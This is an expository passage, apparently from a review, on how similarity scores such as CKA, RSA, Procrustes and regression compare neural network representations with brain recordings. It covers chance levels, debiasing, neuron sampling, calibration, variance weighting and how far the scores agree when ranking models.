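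The chance level of linear CKA has a simple formula. If one shuffles the rows of one system's response matrix, so that its responses no longer belong to the right stimuli, and averages the CKA over every possible order, the result is

√(γ_X γ_Y) / (n − 1),

where γ_X and γ_Y are the effective dimensionalities of the two systems. In the worked example, the chance level is 0.49 for R and A and 0.40 for R and B. A's CKA of 0.47 with R is therefore slightly below chance, while B's 0.97 is far above it.

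For independent random numbers, the formula gives approximately 1/√((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)). With 720 images (n), 1,000 voxels (p) and a layer of 100,000 units (q), this is 0.76. Real recordings usually give a lower value because a few components dominate their variance, which makes their effective dimensionality much smaller than the number of voxels.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much bias in CKA matters for human recordings. They compared two image networks with fMRI responses to 720 images and MEG responses to 1,854 images. They also replaced the recordings with random numbers, or shuffled them so that each response was paired with the wrong image. Random numbers gave high CKA scores. Shuffled fMRI scored only slightly below real fMRI, and shuffled MEG scored the same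 as real MEG.

*Debiased CKA* corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal of each Gram matrix and adjusting the centring to match, so that no stimulus's response is multiplied by itself. Crossnobis distances similarly avoid multiplying a measurement error by itself. The debiased score averages zero for unrelated data and can be negative. In the worked example, it is −0.04 for R and A, the same as their Pearson RSA score, and 0.97 for R and B.

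In Murphy and colleagues' study, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. For the real fMRI data it was small but positive, and it recovered the familiar match between early visual areas and early layers and between later areas and later layers. For MEG there was no detectable match. Ordinary CKA was higher on the real data than on shuffled data by roughly the debiased score. This suggests that ordinary CKA does detect the stimulus-driven match, but that its score also includes a much larger contribution that depends only on the general structure of each data set.

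### Few recorded neurons push scores down

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited sample of stimuli, but not for a limited sample of neurons. Murphy and colleagues had thought that it removed the dependence on the number of units, but Chun and colleagues explain that it does so only when the true similarity is zero. Otherwise, recording too few neurons makes the score too low.

The error comes from the denominator of CKA. The numerator compares neurons in one system with neurons in the other, so missing neurons don't change its average value. The denominator compares each system with itself, which includes comparing every recorded neuron with itself. These self-comparisons inflate the denominator, and they matter most when there are few neurons. If the stimuli are plentiful and all neurons have equal variance, debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

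1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/p)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/q)).

Here γ_X and γ_Y are the effective dimensionalities of the complete populations. If 100 neurons are recorded from a population with 100 effective dimensions, a model that matches the population perfectly and has far more units than dimensions would score 0.71. Two such recordings from identical populations would score 0.50 with each other.

The correction by Chun and colleagues removes self-comparisons of neurons as well as of stimuli. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys viewing thousands of natural images, with about 1,000 electrodes per animal across V1, V4 and IT. They split the electrodes within one area of one animal into two sets. Since both sets sample the same population, the true CKA between them should be 1 on average. The usual estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimator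 came close to 1 with few electrodes.

The corrected CKA between the two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. Networks matched V1 better than IT in absolute terms, but relative to the similarity between monkeys, they matched all three areas about equally well. The usual estimators couldn't have shown this reliably, because their values in V4 and IT were still changing when Chun and colleagues included every electrode.

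Rankings of models can also be wrong. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, analyse how sampling neurons distorts each principal component. Strong components of the population survive in a small sample almost unchanged. Weaker ones blur into each other, so a component measured from the sample is a mixture of many in the population. This lowers both CKA and a version of CCA computed on the top ten components of each system. (With very few stimuli, CCA has the opposite problem and rates everything as identical.)

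In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 sampled neurons, one model shared the brain's three strongest components and another shared the next three. The second model was more similar to the whole population but scored lower in the sample, because sampling had blurred the components it shared. A researcher would have picked the wrong model, and recording more neurons would have helped much more than showing more stimuli.

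Kang and colleagues propose a way to undo the blurring. They assume that the variances of the population's components follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to 1/i^(1+δ). They fit δ to the recording, calculate how much each component should have blurred, and search for the true overlaps between brain and model components that best explain the observed ones. With 20 of the 103 neurons in a recording of V2, the inferred similarity was higher than the measured one for every model, by an amount that varied between models. The correction recovers only the strongest few components, and its accuracy on real brains depends on how well the power law fits. The analysis also assumes that averaging over trials has already removed most of the noise.

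### Calibrating a score against shuffled data

Debiased CKA has a built-in zero point. Most other scores don't have one, but a researcher can estimate their chance levels by shuffling the stimuli of one system many times and recalculating the score each time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns this into a general procedure. Let τ be the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and let s be the observed score. The calibrated score is

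(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, and a perfect score remains 1.

Calibration also has to account for the search over layers. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and many studies report only the best-matching pair. The highest of 768 chance scores is greater than a typical one, so deeper networks look more similar to any other network. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't solve this, because the search still picks the highest of the 768 scores. The procedure instead applies the same shuffle of the stimuli to every layer of one network, finds the best pair's score, and repeats this with new shuffles to get the distribution of best scores expected by chance. Studies that search for the layer that best matches a brain area could use the same correction.

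The paper applies the method to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. It tests 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Some models had about a fifth as many units per layer as there were images, and others had eight times as many units as images, so chance levels were much higher for the larger models.

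Before calibration, CKA between the two kinds of model rose with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and reduced the one for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from wider and deeper networks having higher chance scores, although some trend remains.

Calibration had almost no effect on a different kind of score, *mutual nearest neighbours*. It measures the overlap between each image's ten nearest images in one model and its caption's ten nearest captions in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about 1% (ten neighbours out of 1,023), whatever the width of the network. The score's correlation with language ability stayed near 0.85. CKA with a narrow kernel, which also emphasises nearby stimuli but depends on their exact distances, showed no match after calibration.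 The models seem to become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are.

Shuffling assumes that any order of the stimuli is equally plausible if the two systems are unrelated. Films violate this assumption because the brain's responses at consecutive moments are similar. Shuffling individual moments destroys that similarity and can set the chance level too low, so the analyst has to shuffle whole blocks of time instead. Calibration also does not correct the opposite error, which comes from recording too few neurons.

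### Aligning a model to a shuffled brain

Chance levels matter even more when researchers train a model to resemble a brain, because training can raise the score without making the model more brain-like. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) fine-tuned three small language models on 627 sentences with fMRI responses. The models were trained both to predict the next word and to increase their linear CKA with the responses of language areas, which Rahbar had pooled across people and reduced to 128 components. Rahbar trained control models on the same responses assigned to the wrong sentences, or on random noise of the same size.

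In the smallest model, the CKA with the real fMRI data was 0.10 without the added objective and 0.34 with it, but the control models reached 0.31 with the same data. Across the three model sizes, targets with no correspondence to the brain produced 83% to 92% of the score. The part attributable to the brain was only 0.03 to 0.07, though it was consistently above zero.

The most likely reason is again the small number of stimuli. Each training step calculated CKA on only 16 sentences, but the target had 128 dimensions. The Gram matrix of such a small batch is close to a multiple of the identity matrix whether or not the responses are in the right order. A model can therefore raise its score just by making its representations of the 16 sentences about equally different from one another. This would also raise the model's effective dimensionality, and so the chance level of its CKA with the real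 data.

Rahbar also compared the real fMRI target with its shuffled version, without a model. Their CKA was 0.204 with 128 components, and 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409 with 32, 64 and 256 components. These values are within 1% of k/n, where k is the number of components and n is the number of sentences (627). The chance formula given earlier explains this pattern. If all k components have equal variance, both effective dimensionalities are k, and the formula gives k/(n − 1). Unequal variances lower the baseline, so k/n is an upper estimate that a researcher can calculate before collecting any data.

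This baseline complicates the use of noise ceilings. When Rahbar split the participants into two halves and compared their responses, the CKA was about 0.54, so the aligned model's score of 0.34 seemed to reach 62% of the ceiling. But the two halves would have scored about 0.20 by chance, and neither score has a chance level of zero. Rahbar doesn't subtract the 0.20 from the model's score, because the chance level for a model differs from that for two halves of the data, and the unaligned model scored only 0.10. Reporting the raw score together with that of a model trained on shuffled data avoids the problem.

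These results come from one fMRI data set and one training objective, and Rahbar scored the models on their training sentences. A debiased objective with larger batches might transfer more of the brain's structure. The results are still a serious warning for studies that use ordinary CKA to make networks more brain-like without training a shuffled control.

### Brain-to-brain scores as a yardstick

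A noise ceiling shows how well the best possible model could predict one person's recording, including responses peculiar to that person. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging models instead by how similar healthy brains are to each other. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. The new version also requires that a model's internal activity differ from that of individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another.

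To run the test, a researcher chooses a similarity measure and calculates the distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't larger by the mean or another chosen summary. The researcher must also correct both sets for noise by dividing each score by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the recorded units and one for the fitted mapping. Thobani and colleagues' search for the strictest mapping that works between animals fits this scheme, and Feather and colleagues recommend using the strictest suitable mapping to separate models as sharply as possible.

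By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some popular benchmarks. In macaque IT and in human fMRI responses to natural images, the best models reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals, and they do nearly as well in mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, and in human auditory cortex when similarity is measured by RSA. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers should build new benchmarks for vision rather than pursue small gains on the old ones.

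The test may be too easy, because small samples of neurons and stimuli lower the measured similarity between animals, just as they lower CKA, and a model can then match a target that is too low. Feather and colleagues regard this as a fault of the data and suggest checking whether similarity between animals keeps rising as more neurons, stimuli or repeats are added. If it does, the benchmark needs more data before anyone can say that a model has passed. In mouse visual cortex, for example, showing more stimuli made the animals more consistent with each other.

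Many monkey studies record from two animals, which gives a single brain-to-brain distance. No statistical test on so few numbers could find a significant difference, so the conclusion would depend entirely on whether the model's average distance was larger than the brain-to-brain distance. Failing to find a difference is evidence of similarity only when there are enough animals to detect one.

A model can also score higher than another brain when both are compared with the same brain. Feather and colleagues suggest that a model trained on varied data may capture what brains have in common without the peculiarities of any one brain, and so resemble each brain more closely than brains resemble each other. Such a model would fail a strict test of being indistinguishable from a brain, but it could still be the better description of how brains in general respond.

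## Which dimensions of activity each score rewards

In the worked example, either of two models could seem the better match to recording R. Model A has R's two features with their strengths swapped, and model B has only the category feature. The table lists their scores against R.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised regression, R² for predicting R | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CCA, mean correlation over R's two dimensions | 1.00 | 0.50 |
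| Procrustes similarity | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 0.97 |

A scores better under regression and CCA, and B scores better under the other three. The disagreement isn't due to noise, because the example has none.

Whether A or B is more like R therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know. A is closer to R in which pictures it can tell apart, because B responds identically to a large animal and a small one. B is closer in which property of the pictures most of its activity reflects, since that is category in R and B but size in A.

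### How much a component's variance counts

The scores differ mainly in how heavily they weight each component by its variance. They are easiest to compare when the two systems share the same components and differ only in the strength of each one, as R and A do. Let sᵢ be the singular value of component i in the recording and tᵢ its singular value in the model. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the responses along its component, so its square is proportional to the variance.

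| Score | What a shared component i adds | Share of R's comparison with itself that comes from size |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 50% |
| Unpenalised regression | sᵢ² | 20% |
| Procrustes | sᵢtᵢ | 20% |
| Linear CKA | sᵢ²tᵢ² | 6% |

CCA ignores variance, so size counts as much as category. Procrustes weights each dimension by the product of its standard deviations in the two systems, and CKA by the product of its variances. In R, size has variance 4 and category has variance 16, so when CKA compares R with itself, size adds 4 · 4 = 16 to the numerator and category adds 16 · 16 = 256. B can lack size entirely and still have a CKA of 0.97 with R.

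Model A does worse under CKA than under Procrustes because squaring the singular values widens the mismatch between its strengths and R's.

Regression weights each component only by its variance in the recording, as long as the model contains the component at all. With a ridge penalty, the component's variance in the model also matters, which is why B scores higher than A when the penalty is large. RSA with squared distances weights components much as CKA does, because squared distances add up over components. Spearman correlation weakens this weighting because it uses only the order of the distances.

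### Deleting the small components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt ran an early test of this weighting on a trained network. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they trained simple classifiers to judge a sentence's sentiment from what remained, and scored how far the reduced layer had moved from the full one. They compared this distance with the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, because a smaller change would be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between networks.

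| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeded the yardstick | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% with the full layer, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA changed noticeably, accuracy had fallen below 65%, more than halfway to chance. The order of the three scores matches what we would expect from how each one weights variance.

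When Ding and colleagues compared two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the two copies' seventh layers than between one copy's seventh layer and any other layer of that copy. They suggest that the random starting point mostly affects unimportant components, and that CCA gives those components too much weight.

They then checked which distances follow differences in function. In each set of networks or layers, they used the most accurate member as the reference and tested whether representations with a greater distance from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for four of their tests on language models.

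| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | classifier accuracy on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components | classifier accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | the model's accuracy on unfamiliar sentence types | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
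| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | the model's accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Procrustes was close to the best score in each of the first three tests. It ranked first in the fourth, but no score was very useful there. These benchmarks cover only a few measures of function, and accuracy is a crude one, because classifiers trained on two different layers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

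### Moving CKA while accuracy stays put

If a few high-variance components dominate CKA, then adding one such component should change the score a great deal even when it makes no difference to the network's task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a version of this. Take a response matrix and leave a share ρ of the stimuli in place, at most half of them. Shift the response patterns of all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original matrix and the shifted one approaches

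(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / v) · √γ.

Here m is the mean pattern of the stimuli left in place, v is the average squared length of all the patterns, and γ is the original matrix's effective dimensionality. The direction of the shift doesn't matter. In the worked example, leaving picture 1 in place and shifting the other three gives ⅓ · 1 · 1.21 = 0.40. With 10,000 stimuli and only one left in place, the first factor is about 0.0001. After centring, shifting every stimulus except one is the same as shifting that one in the opposite direction, so a single outlying response pattern can push CKA close to zero.

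The shift creates one new component with more variance than all the others. This component doesn't affect the next layer of a network if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

Davari and colleagues took a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and moved its responses to one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separable. A single linear classifier still labelled both the original and the moved responses with over 90% accuracy, but the CKA between the two sets fell to nearly zero. Moving the response to a single image out of thousands also lowered CKA drastically, though only when the shift was very large.

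They also retrained the classifier to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while imitating its original outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after training that pushed all the layers towards high similarity with each other, and 85.4% after training that pushed them towards low similarity. They also produced a table of layer-by-layer CKA values that looked like a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. In the last hidden layer of the network trained for high similarity, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. They had not specified this change, but it is the kind of shift the theorem describes.

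Ordinary training may seldom produce such shifts, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA. Their warning applies most to networks whose training history is unknown, such as models downloaded from the internet. In brain data, outliers can dominate the score, whether from one stimulus that evokes an unusually large response or from one bad trial in an average of only a few trials.

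### Optimising random numbers towards a recording

Cloos, Li and colleagues (*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, 2024, published 2025) started with a table of random numbers the same size as a brain recording, rather than damaging a real representation by deleting or shifting its components. They adjusted the numbers in small steps, each of which raised the similarity score, until the score was close to 1. Along the way they measured how well the table captured each principal component of the recording, and how well a classifier could read the animal's task from the table.

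The data were five recordings from monkeys, with between 141 and 1,220 neurons each. In two of them, from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field (an area involved in eye movements), the animals saw moving coloured dots and a cue told them to judge either the colour or the motion. The other three came from motor cortex during reaches in eight directions, from IT in response to pictures of eight kinds of object, and from V1 and V2 in response to images of textures and of matched noise. For recordings with a time course, each moment of each condition counted as one stimulus.

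The optimised data captured the component with the highest variance first under every score, but the scores differed in how soon the smaller components followed. In a simple test with two components of unequal variance, data optimised for the Procrustes score captured the second component early, whereas CKA and regression scores were already high before the data captured it. When the variances were equal, the data captured both components at about the same rate under every score. The real recordings showed the same pattern.

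Cloos and colleagues then replaced a recording with random numbers whose components had the same variances. Each component emerged at nearly the same score as before. The order in which a recording's components emerge as the score rises therefore depends largely on how its variance is distributed among them, whatever the neurons encode.

#### How high a score has to be

Cloos and colleagues used the classifier to judge what counts as a good score. For each recording and each score, they found the value at which the optimised data carried 90% of the task information in the recording. In the prefrontal recording, this value ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six scores. For angular Procrustes, the value was about 0.5 in the prefrontal recording but more than 0.8 in the frontal eye field recording.

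Scores differ partly because researchers report them on different scales. The angular Procrustes score is 1 minus the angle divided by 90°, so values of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to cosines of 0.71 and 0.95. Likewise, a CKA of 0.95 is the same result as an angular CKA of 0.80. Changing the scale doesn't change which of two models scores higher, but it can make the same match look mediocre or excellent.

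In the frontal eye field, data optimised for CKA or for unpenalised regression without cross-validation carried less information about the cue than the recording did, even when the scores were close to 1. The same was true of data optimised for cross-validated ridge regression with some penalties. This is probably because several components, including small ones, carry the task information, and a score can approach 1 before the data capture them.

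In other cases, decoding worked better from the optimised data than from the recording. The group suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the recording's smallest components did not improve decoding as much, so the result remains unexplained.

#### Scrambling one component at a time

The optimisation results depend partly on the method, since a trained model could reach the same score by another route. A second test avoids this problem. Cloos and colleagues replaced the responses along one principal component with random numbers of the same variance and compared the altered recording with the original. If λᵢ is the variance of component i and k is the scrambled one, then approximately

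CKA = Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²  and  Procrustes cosine = Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σ λᵢ.

Scrambling a component lowers CKA by an amount that grows with the square of the component's variance, and lowers the Procrustes cosine in proportion to the variance. Measurements on all five recordings fitted these formulas closely. For R, scrambling size leaves a CKA of 0.94 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.80, while scrambling category leaves a CKA of 0.06 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.20.

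#### Does one high score guarantee another?

Cloos and colleagues tested which combinations of scores are possible by optimising data towards two target scores at once. With the frontal eye field recording, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a much lower Procrustes score. A high Procrustes score also guaranteed a high score for unpenalised regression, but not vice versa. The score for ridge regression, cross-validated across experimental conditions, could take almost any value when the Procrustes score was high. CKA and a common form of RSA, the cosine between uncentred RDMs, were mostly independent of each other, but became identical when the RDMs were centred.

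The link from a high Procrustes score to a high CKA score fits how the two scores weight components, because a high Procrustes score requires a match over more of the variance. But the link doesn't always hold. Suppose a recording has 100 components, each with a variance of 1, and a model matches all of them except that one has a variance of 25. The Procrustes similarity is 0.93 but the CKA is only 0.46, because the larger component dominates the model's Gram matrix. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, which holds here too. The guarantee doesn't carry over to CKA because CKA divides by the norms of the Gram matrices, and a Gram matrix with variance spread over many components has a small norm. Such cases should be rarer in recordings where a few components hold most of the variance.

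### When small components are noise

Noise in the recordings is a good reason to give small components little weight. If noise is equally strong in every direction, it makes up a larger share of the measured variance along weak components than along strong ones. In the noisy version of R, where the noise variance is 1 per unit, the true responses account for 80% of the variance along category but only 50% along size.

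A score that ignores variance altogether can't make this distinction. Suppose R had a third unit that recorded only faint noise, unrelated to either model. The mean canonical correlation over R's dimensions would fall from 1.00 to 0.67 for A and from 0.50 to 0.33 for B, however faint the noise was. CKA and Procrustes would hardly change. CCA also cannot measure similarity at all when units outnumber stimuli, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out.

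Variance is only a rough guide to reliability, which researchers can measure directly with repeated trials. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (final version November 2025) measured it using fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs. The method finds rotations that line up two sets of responses, either two repeats from one person or recordings from two people. It fits the rotations on seven-eighths of the images and measures the covariance along each aligned dimension on the rest. If a dimension contains only noise, its covariance averages zero.

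Within a person, the responses had reliable variance over thousands of dimensions, and this variance fell off smoothly as a power law. The signal shared between people extended over hundreds of dimensions, a number limited by the 766 images that everyone had seen. Few of the low-variance dimensions were detectable individually, so the analysis averaged them in groups. When brains were aligned only by anatomy, the shared signal disappeared after about ten dimensions.

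RSA was almost insensitive to the signal in the small components. When the researchers reduced one person's data to its first ten principal components, the RSA correlation with another person's data stayed almost the same. In visual cortex, noise is a reason to give small components less weight, but not to assume they contain no signal.

Low-variance components can also matter for what a system does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network reported both without error on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. If each feature lay along its own component, the easy one would count about 100 times as much as the hard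 one in the network's CKA with itself, and about 10 times as much in its Procrustes score.

This network had very high RSA similarity to networks trained only on the easy feature and very low similarity to those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features from the same inputs. One cause is the order of learning. Features learned first take up more variance, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so two networks can solve the same task with dissimilar activity.

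Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that scores should ignore variance. Their network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer have no effect on them, and a score that weighted every dimension equally would mostly compare dimensions that have no effect. They doubt that a better formula alone can solve the problem, and recommend first describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then testing which parts of its activity cause that behaviour. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), raises the more speculative possibility that, if brains also represent simple features most strongly, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording and still miss its most complex signals.

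In the worked example, R's responses alone therefore cannot show whether size matters to the animal's behaviour. An experimenter could train the animal to sort the pictures by size and then silence R's second unit. If the animal could no longer sort them, B would be the worse model of its behaviour, despite B's CKA of 0.97.

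## How far the scores agree when they rank models

In the worked example, RSA, CKA and Procrustes similarity rank model B higher, while unpenalised regression and CCA rank model A higher. The example was designed to produce this disagreement, and real networks might rank similarly under every score, because a network that resembles the brain in one respect may resemble it in others. Several groups have tested this by computing many scores for the same networks or brain regions.

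*Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores that different measures give to networks matched against brain recordings. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, quote three correlations from it. Across the networks, ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and at 0.67 with CKA scores. RSA and CKA scores had the lowest correlation, 0.64, although the two measures give the same score when RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and centring. The three correlations don't include Procrustes or CCA.

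Yamins and Nayebi describe the three scores as reasonably correlated. For a leaderboard, the more important quantity is how often two scores rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. If both scores are normally distributed, the expected share of reversed pairs is arccos(r)/180°, which gives 24%, 27% and 28% for the three correlations. Most reversals would involve networks with similar scores, which are the pairs researchers are most likely to argue about.

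Even these correlations may overstate the agreement between good models. Suppose half the networks in a set are untrained, and the trained half scores d standard deviations higher on both measures. If the two measures correlate at w within each half, their correlation over the whole set is

(w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

With d = 3 and w = 0, the correlation is 0.69. Two scores could correlate about as strongly as those in Soni and colleagues' study even if they agree only in being higher, on average, for trained networks than for untrained ones. A correlation across both groups is weak evidence that two scores rank the trained networks similarly, so researchers also need to report the correlation within the trained group.

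Yamins and Nayebi suggest two possible reasons for the remaining disagreement. One is that a network may contain several copies of the same feature, which affects RSA and CKA but not regression. In the worked example, replacing model A's category unit with 16 copies of it makes A's Gram matrix exactly four times R's, so A's CKA rises from 0.47 to 1, while its score under unpenalised regression stays at 1. The other is that the electrodes happened to sample one kind of neuron too often. If R had four identical size neurons instead of one, A's CKA would be 0.86 and B's 0.71, which reverses their order. The correlations alone can't show whether the disagreement comes from extra copies, which are a real difference between model and brain, or from uneven sampling, which is an accident of the recording.

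### Agreement on broad trends

The scores agree best on large differences between models. Trained networks match visual cortex better than untrained ones under both RSA, which Storrs and colleagues used, and ridge regression, which Canatar and colleagues used. The scores agree less on whether early layers match early visual areas and late layers match late areas. Regression usually shows this pattern, as did debiased CKA in Murphy and colleagues' fMRI data, but Storrs and colleagues found it with RSA only after reweighting the networks' features.

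Fitting can also change the result in one brain area without changing the main finding. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) compared networks trained with and without category labels. Its main score was *voxel-encoding RSA*, which first predicts each voxel from the network's features and then builds an RDM from the predicted responses. Repeating the analysis with classic RSA, which involves no fitting, gave lower scores throughout, but the networks trained without labels still did as well as the others, or better. The exception was anterior occipitotemporal cortex in a data set of objects shown at different orientations, where the networks trained with labels scored higher on classic RSA.

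*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) reports a stronger case of agreement. In every network, layer and person tested, the dimensions of a network's activity that recur in other networks were also the ones most similar to human fMRI responses. A simulation showed that the method could have found no such relationship. The variation in brain similarity across dimensions was highly consistent whether the mapping used ridge regression, unpenalised regression or one-to-one matching.

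Maps of the cortex can also agree closely. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, RSA maps made with Pearson and Spearman correlation correlated at 0.99 across patches of cortex. The CKA and Pearson RSA maps correlated at 0.91 and differed in object-responsive and early visual areas, but both maps showed the same three hubs of shared activity. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.91 means the two measures order about 14% of pairs differently.

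These correlations are across patches of cortex, not models, so they show that RSA and CKA mostly agree on where in the brain a network matches. That is easier to agree on than which of two networks matches better, because some patches respond strongly to pictures and others hardly at all, and almost any reasonable score will vary widely across them.

A larger check appeared in November 2026 in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which scored more than 600 vision models with regression and repeated its scaling analyses with RSA and debiased CKA, each in a classic and a voxel-encoding version. To limit computation, the check reused the layers that regression had chosen for each brain area, so it doesn't show whether other layers would have scored higher with RSA or CKA. It also used raw scores without noise correction, so their absolute values aren't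 comparable between data sets. Checks of this kind are most useful for trends, such as whether the match improves with more training data, and much less useful for ranking models with similar scores.

Even under one score, the order of good models is often unclear. When Storrs and colleagues fitted nine trained networks to human IT, no two networks differed by more than the variation between people. If the true differences are that small, noise and minor choices of method can change the ranking even if the scores are not fundamentally in conflict.

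*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews several studies that conflict on whether better or larger networks are more brain-like. Brain-Score results rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then levelled off. One study using RSA found that neither a network's size nor its architecture significantly improved its match to people's similarity judgements. Another found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. However, these studies used different data as well as different scores, so the choice of score may not explain the conflict.

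### Telling families of models apart

A different way to compare scores is to give each one a problem with a known answer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, took 35 vision models and asked whether each score rated two models from the same family as more alike than two from different families. There were six families: convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with labels or without, plus ConvNeXt (convolutional networks with features borrowed from transformers) and Swin (transformers that process images in local windows). The measure of success was

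d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances).

A d′ of 2 means the two averages are two standard deviations apart. The table gives d′ for four of the 15 pairs of families and the average over all 15.

| Families compared | RSA | Soft matching | Procrustes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: with and without labels | 2.37 | 2.85 | 1.47 | 0.23 |
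| Transformers: with and without labels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Convolutional and transformer, both with labels | 1.79 | 2.07 | 3.22 | 1.25 |
| ConvNeXt and Swin | 3.22 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 3.79 | 3.61 | 3.20 | 2.38 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that, among scores that fit a map, those with stricter maps separate model families better. The averages support this, but the results for individual pairs of families are less consistent. Procrustes separated convolutional networks from transformers better than soft matching did, although soft matching is stricter, and no score clearly separated transformers trained with labels from those trained without. A few easily separated pairs, with d′ near 10, also raise the averages considerably.

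The strict scores look nearly equal on a second measure of success, which is how often a score gives a higher similarity to a random pair of models from the same family than to a random pair from different families. RSA did so 91.2% of the time, soft matching 90.9%, Procrustes 89.9% and regression 81.1%. The evidence that regression does worse than the other three is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the order among those three.

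Stricter maps don't always separate systems better. In the tests by Thobani and colleagues, soft matching was worse than ridge regression at telling the layers of a network apart. Those tests compared copies of one design from different random starting points, so a good score had to be unaffected by differences between copies. Wu and colleagues instead compared families of different designs, and a score does well on that test if it reflects any trace of the design.

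#### Combining several scores

The same group extended the study in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, last revised in February 2026. It added CKA and two versions of CCA, and tested the fitted maps on held-out images. The average d′ was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for Procrustes, 2.09 for regression, 1.55 for projection-weighted CCA and 1.02 for SVCCA.

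The group then applied the scores to fMRI responses from four people who saw the same 1,000 photographs. A good score should rate the same visual area in two people as more alike than different areas in two people. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the areas better than regression did. RSA and CKA also best recovered the order of areas along the visual pathway. The group left out CCA because the areas had so many voxels relative to the number of photographs that its scores were inflated. Having too few photographs for the number of voxels may also have hurt regression, which had no ridge penalty here.

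The scores also formed groups by how similarly they rated pairs of models. RSA, CKA and soft matching agreed strongly, Procrustes and regression agreed moderately, and the two versions of CCA agreed with each other but less with the rest. Procrustes may have grouped with regression because this paper's version ignores the scale of each unit.

Because the scores seem to carry different information, the paper combines them with *similarity network fusion*, a method from genomics. Each score defines a network in which models that are more similar by that score have stronger links. The method repeatedly updates each network by mixing in the average of the others, passing information mainly through each model's five nearest neighbours. Links that appear under several scores grow stronger, and weak links that appear under only one fade. Finally, the method averages the networks.

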